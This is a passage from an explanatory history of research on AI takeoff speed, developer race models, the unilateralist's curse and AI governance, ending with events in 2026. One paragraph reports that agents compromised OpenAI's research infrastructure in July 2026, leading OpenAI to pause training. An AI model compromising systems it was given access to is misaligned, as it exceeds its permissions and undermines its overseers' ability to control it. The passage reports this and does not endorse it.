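When recalcitrance falls, the solution is I = 1 / (1 − 0.1t), where t is the time in years. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and I becomes infinite at ten years. No real machine can become infinitely intelligent, so the assumptions must fail at some point, perhaps because the AI runs out of hardware. But there would be little warning, because after five years the system is only twice as capable as when it started, and an observer could easily mistake its growth for exponential growth.

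Bostrom thought recalcitrance might well be low around human level. If software is the last missing piece, there may already be enough computers to run many copies of it, or to run it at high speed, as soon as someone finds it. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* gives arguments on both sides. Manufacturing costs tend to fall as an industry gains experience, which looks like falling recalcitrance, although some of the fall comes from technical progress in other industries. On the other hand, people who try to optimise a system often get diminishing returns.

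The formula makes these disagreements easier to locate, but it cannot predict anything without numbers. Intelligence has no agreed unit, and recalcitrance can only be inferred from its effects, so if a system improves slowly, people can always say afterwards that its recalcitrance was high.

### Data from six kinds of software

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) was the period's main attempt to use data to study how fast AI might improve itself. MIRI collected the data to better understand the microeconomics of an intelligence explosion. A self-improving AI would be software, so Grace looked at how quickly existing software had improved and whether it improved smoothly or in jumps. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably took between half a year and five years to become twice as good, an intelligence explosion might take about that long.

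Some of her best data came from Boolean satisfiability contests, in which a program has to find out whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. The organisers ran the programs on fixed hardware and reused many problems in later contests, so she could compare the best times from year to year. Three contests gave her 190,074 results on 3,015 problems.

| Domain | What Grace measured | What she found |
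|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability | Solving times in the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests | Performance rose 5–15% a year, depending on the type of problem |
| Chess and Go | Playing strength | Chess programs gained about 50 rating points a year over four decades, and Go programs about one handicap stone a year over three; hardware seemed to account for about half |
| Factoring | The largest number anyone had factored | It grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades; the contribution of hardware was unclear |
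| Physics simulations | Effective speed | About half the gain came from hardware |
| Operations research | Speed at planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers | Some programs roughly doubled in speed each year on modern hardware; other kinds of problem were less consistent |
| Machine learning | Accuracy at tasks such as transcription, translation and vision | Gains in percentage accuracy shrank steeply, although some vision tasks had recently sped up |

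Overall, better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Progress was mostly incremental and fairly smooth from year to year. This supports Hanson's picture of many small insights and makes it less likely that a single discovery would put one team far ahead. But people had made all these improvements, and Grace pointed out that superhuman researchers would probably work faster, so her rates did not show how fast progress would be once machines did the research.

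Whether progress was speeding up depended partly on the units used to measure it. Each doubling of a chess program's speed doubles the number of positions it can examine but adds a roughly constant number of rating points. Progress from regular doublings in speed therefore looks exponential when measured in positions and linear when measured in rating points.

The largest gap in Grace's data was the amount of skilled work behind each improvement, which she needed to calculate returns on reinvestment. Even if one person wrote a chess program, it was hard to find out how many hours the work took or how many of the ideas came from other people. Her choice of domains may also have been biased towards fast progress, because people are more likely to write about algorithms that have improved quickly. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) made a similar criticism of a claim by the US president's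 science advisers, which relied on a single example, linear solvers. The most important link, from better AI to faster AI research, was impossible to measure in 2013 because no AI was doing a significant amount of research.

### Measurements from AI companies

AI systems now do a good deal of AI research, and their makers have begun to publish figures on how much. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work. An agent is an AI program that carries out tasks with many steps. Before June, total agent time had been less than total human time.

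In November, OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), reported that agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Their abilities were uneven. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models).

A day of an agent's time may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's. In the September figures, planning made up a minimal share of agents' output, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in. People still decided what to work on. OpenAI expected overall progress to rise more slowly than its activity figures, because the tasks hardest to automate become the bottleneck.

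METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the effect on progress itself by examining Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for eleven weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models are improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative,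 as Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

The 80% figure is also in dispute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power to test their ideas. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. Once he counts the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives an older explanation for faster progress that doesn't involve feedback. It found a speed-up on three of four measures and linked it to the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

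An explosion requires acceleration that sustains itself, not just faster progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff or computing power. The paper's test is an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of improvement rises when the technology gets 1% better. Below 1, percentage growth slows towards zero; at exactly 1, growth is exponential; above 1, percentage growth accelerates. In the cases worked above from Bostrom's formula, the elasticity is 1 when recalcitrance is constant and 2 when it falls as 1/I.

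They calculate that AI would pass the threshold if a one-point rise on an index of model capability made AI research at least 15% more productive. Since the launch of coding agents, the figure has been about 9% and seems to be rising. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9% to 15% would take an increase of only about two-thirds. The answer therefore depends heavily on which rough inputs one chooses. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

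So far, events look more like Hanson's account of innovation. Progress has come from large workforces, enormous hardware purchases and several competing companies, and no single system has pulled ahead by secretly rewriting itself. But Yudkowsky was right that AI would become an important input to its own improvement. The acceleration has also appeared inside AI companies before any large effect on world economic growth, whereas in the combustion scenario the whole economy speeds up gradually.

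The company figures do not show what would happen if people were no longer needed, which was central to Yudkowsky's argument. They come mostly from tasks with clear answers, and real work may be harder. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that estimates based on benchmarks exaggerate the length of task that AI can reliably do inside OpenAI by a factor of 33. The current pace is also not a reliable guide to whether the threshold is near. In the model behind *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), which has a number much like Yudkowsky's k, a system can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate, or progress rapidly without being self-amplifying.

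There is some evidence on whether people have time to correct mistakes. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models for two weeks. It still had time to stop and make repairs, which it would not have in a takeoff lasting hours. In August it put further restrictions on its Astra model. The computing power assigned to that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by moving computing power to other models.

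## Modelling races between developers

A company that stops work to repair its systems, as OpenAI did in July 2026, gives its rivals time to catch up. Strategy researchers had worried about this since at least 2009, and by 2013 they had a small mathematical model of how rivalry might lead developers to neglect safety.

### Why states might race, and why they might agree not to

Carl Shulman of the Singularity Institute wrote the first of these papers, *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), in reply to a common argument that regulation to slow down work on advanced AI, and so allow time to make it safe, would fail because countries compete. People who made this argument pointed to failed attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how AI and nuclear weapons differ, and Shulman and Armstrong (2011) set out the comparison in more detail.

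Researchers worried mainly that during an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few months could become a lead of many technological generations, perhaps enough to disarm a nuclear power safely. Automated weapons worried them less, because a country with slightly worse drones than its rival can still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. Leads of a few months are common. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, even though the Soviet Union had spies in the American project and Britain had taken part in it. A state that wanted such an advantage, or feared that a rival would get it, would have good reason to hurry.

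The same advantage gives states a reason to agree not to race. The world has lived with several nuclear powers since the 1950s, and one more is not an overwhelming threat to the others. In an AI race, every state would risk domination by the winner and an accident that could kill everyone. Shulman and Armstrong therefore thought states had more to gain from agreements to control AI than from nuclear treaties.

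Suppose two equally matched states race for a prize worth 100, with a 30% chance of an accident that leaves both with nothing. Each can expect 0.7 × 0.5 × 100 = 35. If they agree to go slowly and share the prize, cutting the risk to 5%, each can expect 0.95 × 50 = 47.5. But a state that races in secret while the other keeps the agreement might have a 90% chance of winning the race, and could expect 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63, against 7 for the other state. Both prefer the agreement to an open race, but each does better by racing whatever the other does, so the agreement holds only if each can catch the other cheating in time.

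Shulman and Armstrong expected this to be very difficult. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, specialised equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor scientists and machines throughout each country. Sanctions might also come too late, because a state that had secretly set off an intelligence explosion could withstand them. They suggested that early AI systems might help, since a power that gained a decisive advantage from them could enforce safety rules and take the remaining steps slowly. However, that power would first have to win the most dangerous part of the race without an accident.

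### How the race model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first true AI, which everyone expects to be extremely powerful.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ |
| s | The safety level it chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety) |
| c − s | Its score; the team with the highest score builds its AI first |
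| e | Enmity, or how much each team dislikes a rival's success, from 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much capability matters compared with taking risks |

The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. A team does not care who succeeds when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Each team chooses its safety level to maximize its expected payoff. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

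Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − D. The follower would then win, with an expected payoff of about s − D. If it lets the leader win, the leader's AI works with probability s and the follower expects (1 − e)s. The follower is indifferent between the two when

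s − D = (1 − e)s

which gives es = D, or s = D/e. The leader can be this safe without tempting the follower to overtake. If D/e is more than 1, the leader can choose total safety.

With D = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70%. With e = 0.5, its safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. The leader cannot do better by changing only its own safety level. In the second case, for example, the follower's safety level is 0.3, and the leader would lose if it raised its own above 0.6. The more capable team still wins, as it would have if both had been careful, so cutting corners only makes the AI more dangerous.

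Armstrong and colleagues also considered teams with less information. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all teams choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. But it also takes ε more risk in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, the equilibrium is s = c/(en − e + 1), with the same maximum.

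The paper gives a formula for the total chance of disaster in each case, averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have. These are some results:

| Teams | e | μ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
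| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

### Enmity, rivals and information

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a higher μ, because a team then gains less by skimping on safety. When μ is close to zero, capability hardly matters, and in the only equilibrium, no team takes any precautions.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams but 0.5% with five. In this version only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. Armstrong and colleagues still recommended encouraging teams to merge, and did not think this result was a good reason to split them up.

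Surprisingly, information can make the race more dangerous. The race is safest when no team knows even its own capability. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the best two sometimes find that they are almost level, and neither can then take many precautions without risking defeat. A team that knows only its own capability sometimes discovers that it is weak and can win only by taking large risks. The second and third rows of the table show that either kind of knowledge can be the more dangerous.

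Ignorance of one's own capability was a fair description of the field in 2013, when organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would work. The paper tentatively suggests that teams keep their knowledge private when enmity or μ is high and share more when both are low, but it acknowledges that secrecy can damage the trust an agreement needs.

The formulas also imply, though the paper does not discuss it, that if each of two teams knows only its own capability and μ is 1, the chance of disaster is still about 33% when enmity is almost zero and the teams barely care who wins. This is because a team wins only when its rival is weaker, and in this equilibrium the weaker team is also less careful. If the stronger team became much more cautious, it would lose to a more reckless rival. So a race can be dangerous even when the developers hardly dislike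 one another, as long as each expects that the team that would win in its place would be less careful.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues presented the model as simple and listed several ways to refine it.

The model assumes that only one team wins and that the smallest lead in score guarantees victory. This makes close races particularly dangerous, because a tiny cut in safety can decide the outcome. If takeoff is slow and several companies end up with similar systems, finishing second is not so bad and there is less reason to take risks. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, studied races in which a lead only raises the probability of winning. They found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead raises that probability a lot.

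An earlier version of their work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, also qualifies the 2013 result about information. It describes two opposing effects of revealing what rivals can do. Competitors who learn that they are far apart relax, while those who learn that they are close start cutting corners. The danger of publicity therefore depends on how evenly matched the competitors are and how much a small lead is worth. The 2013 result is a reason not to assume that openness always helps, but it is a poor basis for a general policy of secrecy.

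In the model, safety is a single variable, and increasing it always slows development. In practice, some safety work also improves the product, since customers do not want an AI that ignores their instructions. Other safety work costs money but causes no delay, and a team can publish a safety technique for its rivals to use. A better model would include some precautions that cause no delay and others that cause long delays. The danger would then come from teams skipping the slow ones, such as holding back a system that already seems to work.

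The teams also cannot bargain, and they choose only once. Real developers compete again with each new generation of models. A company can slow down, see whether others follow, and speed up again if they don't, which makes cooperation easier than in a single race. But a company that expects the next model to settle the contest has little reason to protect a reputation for restraint. Armstrong and colleagues mentioned that agreements could move teams away from the equilibrium, but they did not model how anyone would reach or enforce one.

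Finally, every team in the 2013 model knows exactly how dangerous its AI is, so teams cannot differ in their opinion of the risk. In their 2011 paper, Shulman and Armstrong had expected the competitors with the most optimistic view of the risk, or the most cavalier attitude to it, to be more likely to take the lead.

### The unilateralist's curse

Honest disagreement can cause harm even without rivalry. Suppose several people all want what is best for the world, and any of them could take some action alone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each judges independently whether the action would do good. If it would do harm, most of them may see this, but the harm happens if even one of them misjudges it and acts. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem after the winner's curse in auctions, where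 the winning bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value.

If each of N people has a probability p of wrongly thinking a harmful action is good, the chance that at least one of them acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

| People who could act | Chance that someone acts, if p = 10% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

In the paper's example, the action has a true value of −1, and people's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone wrongly judges the action worthwhile about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%, even though nobody has become more careless or selfish. The formula assumes that their errors are independent. If they all read the same reports and make the same mistakes, extra people add less risk.

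One of the paper's historical cases is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. The rabbits became the country's most reviled pests. Many other people could have released them.

The curse also works in reverse when everyone must agree, because a single pessimist can block something worthwhile. Suppose five AI companies consider a joint slowdown that would be beneficial, and each has a 90% chance of recognising this. The chance that all five join is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

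Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could share their evidence first, hold a vote, or follow existing laws and customs. Someone who cannot consult the others can assume that everyone else has decided against acting and ask whether acting still seems right. In one calculation, four people do best if each acts only when the estimated value is above 1, instead of above 0. Even letting only the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though it is hard to imagine anyone adopting that rule. The paper's real-world example of restraint is the moratorium on recombinant DNA research that American microbiologists agreed to in 1974, which held until a conference drew up guidelines the following year.

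One objection is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, and most others with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues replied that we may remember the successes better than the failures. They also thought that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons, in which case the unilateralist's curse would have partly offset that deference.

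In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Stuart Armstrong (2016) accepted the mathematics but doubted that the problem is common, since society already has institutions to deal with overoptimistic individuals. For example, a chemist who finds a promising drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. Armstrong thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and that future AI fell into all three categories.

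### How developers behaved in 2026

By 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were discussing racing in much the same terms. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in September that commercial incentives could cause a "race to the bottom" and that companies had to slow the improvement of their models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, whatever its competitors did. These evaluators would check whether a company kept its promises, which is a voluntary and much smaller version of the intrusive monitoring that Shulman and Armstrong thought a treaty would need.

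OpenAI soon said it would do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Sam Altman, its chief executive, also hinted at a joint safety plan in an interview for *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026). The 2013 model left out this bargaining, which has not been easy. Amodei wanted a waiver from American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had taken staff through three proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicted that getting every leading developer to agree would be hard.

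In November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model regardless of what other companies did. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the files that contain the trained model, from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company would also try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones.

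Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead were three months, the delay would use up half of it. The race model predicts roughly this behaviour from a leader that knows it is ahead, since it can give up some of its lead for safety.

A delay in pretraining does not delay progress by the same amount, because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that the postponement would set back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thought its model slightly underestimated the effect. Even so, Anthropic probably gave up much less of its lead than the length of the delay suggests, so the delay is only weak evidence that a leading company will make large sacrifices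 for safety.

The 14-day wait could matter more. Lifland expected that if Anthropic kept to it throughout takeoff, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei has also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimated would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians from the group's own model, with wide uncertainty.

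Amodei does not want to stop altogether, partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) illustrates this reasoning with made-up numbers. If a company thinks a fast transition has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's, it should not drop out alone. The logic is sound, but several companies could each believe this about themselves, and they can't all be right. Another commenter wondered whether the pause was just a normal gap between training runs, with the staff and computers busy on later stages of training, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it was.

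Amodei also argues that competition can improve safety. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The 2013 model does not include this reward for being careful. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race, which he considers a poor trade if even Anthropic's own precautions are far from adequate. The model supports part of his objection, because a strong new competitor close behind the leader reduces D and therefore the leader's safety.

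Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about China. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than that lead allows, and so would probably require an international agreement. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate such an agreement. If China were determined to race anyway, he would want American developers to resume as slowly as they could without losing.

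## What the researchers proposed for policy and governance

Proposals similar to Lifland's call for a pause and an international agreement already existed by 2013. People had suggested bans, treaties, review boards and worldwide surveillance to control advanced AI, but hardly anyone had worked out how these would operate. Governance work before 2017 consisted mostly of one survey, a few papers on general questions and two historical case studies.

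### The options in 2013

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, sorted the existing proposals into three groups. The first was social measures, which they divided into five kinds. The second was external constraints on an AI, such as keeping it on an isolated computer. The third was internal design, which means building an AI whose own goals make it safe. Sotala had released a first version of the survey in July 2013.

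| Social measure | Example | Sotala and Yampolskiy's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wait, because AGI is remote or harmless | Unreasonable without great confidence in a doubtful claim |
| Integrate AI into society | Make laws under which AIs respect human property | Works only if many AIs are already safe and takeoff is slow |
| Regulate research | Review boards, treaties, surveillance, public money for safety work | Worth supporting, but the best form is unclear |
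| Enhance people | Copy human minds onto computers so that people can keep up | Possibly useful, but AI may come first |
| Give up the technology | Ban AGI research or restrict hardware | Not viable |

The proposal to integrate AI into society came largely from Hanson. He thought people need not care much what AIs want, as long as the AIs obey the law and respect property. Humans could then live on their accumulated wealth, much as retired people do now. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied by pointing to Britain's working horses, whose number fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924 because the wage at which a horse could still compete with an engine did not pay for its feed. They also argued that enforcing the law against AIs more capable than people would require other AIs that were already safe. They therefore gave priority to designing safe AIs.

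The survey's section on regulation shows how little detail the proposals contained. Yampolskiy had proposed boards to review AGI research, modelled on the university boards that approve medical studies. The legal scholar Richard Posner wanted a federal board that could forbid dangerous projects. The survey describes a treaty proposed by the writer Wilson as possibly the most detailed plan so far. Under it, experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research, and if there was, states would have to regulate or temporarily prohibit it. Nobody had a workable test for which research counted as AGI. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) still listed review boards as a way to reduce risk, but warned that a board might misjudge a project or never hear about a secret one.

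Enforcement would require monitoring. Shulman had suggested that early AI systems could analyse surveillance data, or act as treaty inspectors that report only violations, so that states could admit them without giving away secrets. Sotala and Yampolskiy considered mass surveillance ethically problematic and thought voters were unlikely to accept it because of AI risk alone. But they noted that advanced research usually needs large investments, which inspectors might detect by less drastic means. Their point is stronger now that leading AI companies depend on enormous purchases of hardware.

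They still supported regulation in general because they thought an arms race was one of the worst possible outcomes. This argument rests on how bad the alternative is and gives little reason to expect regulation to work. A single country could defeat regulation by refusing to take part, and so could researchers who obeyed the letter of the rules but regarded them as a nuisance.

Sotala and Yampolskiy were much less sympathetic to bans, and knew of no general-purpose technology that people had given up for good. Supporters of a ban pointed out that China had once renounced seafaring and Japan had given up firearms, but both countries later reversed course. One writer proposed destroying powerful computer processors, then changed his mind. Gwern Branwen more practically suggested regulating the few expensive factories that make advanced chips, since nobody could build one in secret.

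### Why markets and governments provide too little protection

A year after the first version of the survey, seven researchers, including Bostrom, Ord and Nick Beckstead, wrote *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a Future of Humanity Institute policy brief for governments. It covers synthetic biology, geoengineering, distributed manufacturing and artificial general intelligence, and gives four reasons why societies neglect such risks.

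Protection from a global catastrophe is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits whether or not they paid for it. Even a large country captures only a small part of the value of its own efforts, so it spends too little. The risks are also unprecedented. In an ordinary market, a few people who foresee a danger can bet on it and move the price, but governments that share the cost of a public good must first agree on how likely the danger is. The costs of regulation also fall mainly on an industry while the benefits are spread across the public, so the industry has more reason to lobby against it than the public has to lobby for it. Many of the people who would benefit from protection are not yet born and cannot vote.

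The brief also has an estimate of what protection would be worth. The world economy produced about $70 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 3%, and with no growth, all future production was worth 70 / 0.03, or more than $2,000 trillion. Participants at FHI's 2008 conference had put the chance of a technological catastrophe within a century at over 10%, which is about 0.1% a year. If a catastrophe destroyed a tenth of the value of civilisation, the expected loss was

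$2,000 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1 = $200 billion a year

The calculation gives the value of removing the risk completely, which no known policy could do. Its 10% figure came from an informal poll of people who had chosen to attend a conference on catastrophes. It is most useful for showing that even a much smaller risk would justify spending more than governments were spending.

The recommendations were cautious. Governments could commission an independent review like the Stern Review on the economics of climate change, add these dangers to their risk registers, and set up a contact point where scientists could report safety concerns anonymously. Of the brief's 16 measures, several concern pathogens and only one deals specifically with AI: subsidies for safe virtual environments in which developers could build and test new systems.

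One brief proposed requiring research institutes in dangerous fields to buy insurance against catastrophic accidents. Riskier work would then cost more, giving institutes a reason to choose safer projects. But insurers set premiums from past losses, and the brief warns that history is no guide to how often such accidents will happen. No insurer could pay for the worst accidents, either.

### Should developers share their work?

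OpenAI started in December 2015 with a promise of openness. Elon Musk, one of its founders, thought the best defence against misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Bostrom examined whether openness was a good idea in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016). He knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the question directly.

Bostrom thought sharing looked good in the short run, because any number of people can use the same software at almost no extra cost. Over a somewhat longer period, secrecy has one advantage, because companies invest in research partly to profit from ideas their competitors don't have. A law that made every company publish might therefore reduce research. Some incentives would remain, since inventors would still have a head start while others copied their ideas, and talented researchers prefer employers who let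 them publish. Bostrom's best guess was that a developer who chose to be more open would speed up AI, but he could not tell whether a rule requiring everyone to be more open would do the same.

He was concerned with two long-term problems. The first was the control problem, his name for alignment. The second was the political problem of how to ensure that whoever controls such AI uses it for the common good.

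Openness makes the control problem harder because it brings competitors closer together and, as in the 2013 race model, a smaller lead leaves less room for caution. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer with a one-year lead can do this work and still finish first, but one with a one-month lead can't. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

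The effect of openness on the political problem is less clear. Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness makes it less likely that a small group will keep all the benefits. But it also makes a singleton less likely, meaning a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which might be a tyranny or a democratic world government. If a future technology made it cheap to engineer a devastating microbe and very expensive to stop one, someone would probably release one in a world with many independent powers. Bostrom judged that the political effects of openness were probably bad on balance for existential risk.

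He used a simple model to show who might win an open race. He assumed that each researcher finds any given key idea at a rate of r per year, and that building AI takes k such ideas. In y years, one researcher finds a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and a group of n researchers finds it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). The group is (q/p)ᵏ times as likely as one researcher to find all k ideas.

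Suppose each person finds any given idea at a rate of 0.1 per year. If AI needs three ideas and everyone works in secret, a group of ten is about 290 times as likely as one person to succeed within a year. If everyone shares their ideas and only one is missing, the group is 6.6 times as likely. Openness therefore helps small groups when the last obstacle is an idea, but when the last obstacle is computing power, it helps whoever owns the most computers, usually large companies and rich states. The present industry looks more like the second case.

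Another argument for openness was that it could improve safety. Developers get more feedback about whether a system works than about whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about its safety. Outside experts could correct this bias, but only if they have access. Bostrom reached a separate conclusion about each kind of openness.

| What a developer shares | Bostrom's view |
|---|---|
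| Science and source code | Good in the short run, but risky close to the end of a race |
| Safety techniques | Good, if sharing them does not reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed, since it helps society prepare but might intensify a race |
| Goals and governance | Generally good, because rivals have less to fear from one another |

A developer could be open at first and secretive later, since early ideas will have spread by the time they matter. But Bostrom pointed out that openness would then no longer be a credible promise to share the benefits. OpenAI illustrates the problem, as it now keeps its strongest models proprietary.

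That summer, Krakovna (2016) reported in *Clopen AI* that people in AI safety still disagreed about openness, and asked which aspects of research should be open and which closed. Ten years later the dispute is mainly about open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and adapt. Bostrom did not treat weights as a separate category, although someone who has them can run a finished system without paying to train it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes several tiers of release, using risk assessment and demonstrated safety to decide how open a model should be. This is close to Bostrom's approach of judging each kind of openness by its effects, but it is not yet general practice.

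### Criteria for a good policy

Bostrom also worked with Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, another FHI researcher, on what good policy for superintelligence would look like. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2016), they asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change the priorities of people with very different political philosophies, without trying to choose between those philosophies. They called this a "vector field" approach because it gives a direction in which to move from many starting points. They substantially revised the paper in 2018 and arranged its criteria under four headings.

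Efficiency means making the total benefit as large as possible, which includes fairly rapid progress, safety, and avoiding chaos during the transition. It also includes "conditional stabilization", meaning that if countries' failure to cooperate would otherwise lead the world to destroy itself, someone should be able to prevent this, perhaps through a singleton, intensive surveillance or strict controls on dangerous knowledge.

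Allocation is about who gets the benefits. Bostrom and colleagues argued that everyone should share the gains from superintelligence because everyone would share the risk, including a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They thought generosity might come to cost very little relative to total wealth. Paying everyone on Earth $40,000 a year would cost about $300 trillion, several times the output of the world economy in 2017, but only 5% of output if the economy doubled about six times. In such a world, a rich state that gave away 0.1% rather than nothing could make an enormous difference, while raising that to 1% may not matter much. They also wanted to prevent unnecessary concentration of wealth and power, an aim that is hard to reconcile with giving someone the means to stabilise the world by force.

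The third heading, population, concerns digital minds. If such minds can suffer, people might mistreat huge numbers of them without noticing. A digital citizen with a vote could also swing elections by making a million copies that all vote the same way. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict copying, or let people buy influence by paying for copies.

Process is about how to make decisions when the subject is new and technical, events move faster than institutions usually do, and familiar principles stop working.

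These criteria help identify what a plan has left out, but a legislator could not have turned them into a bill. An earlier version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, acknowledges in its abstract that concrete options would need more work. The reader's guide, *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, says, "this is not a policy proposal."

### Szilárd and Asilomar

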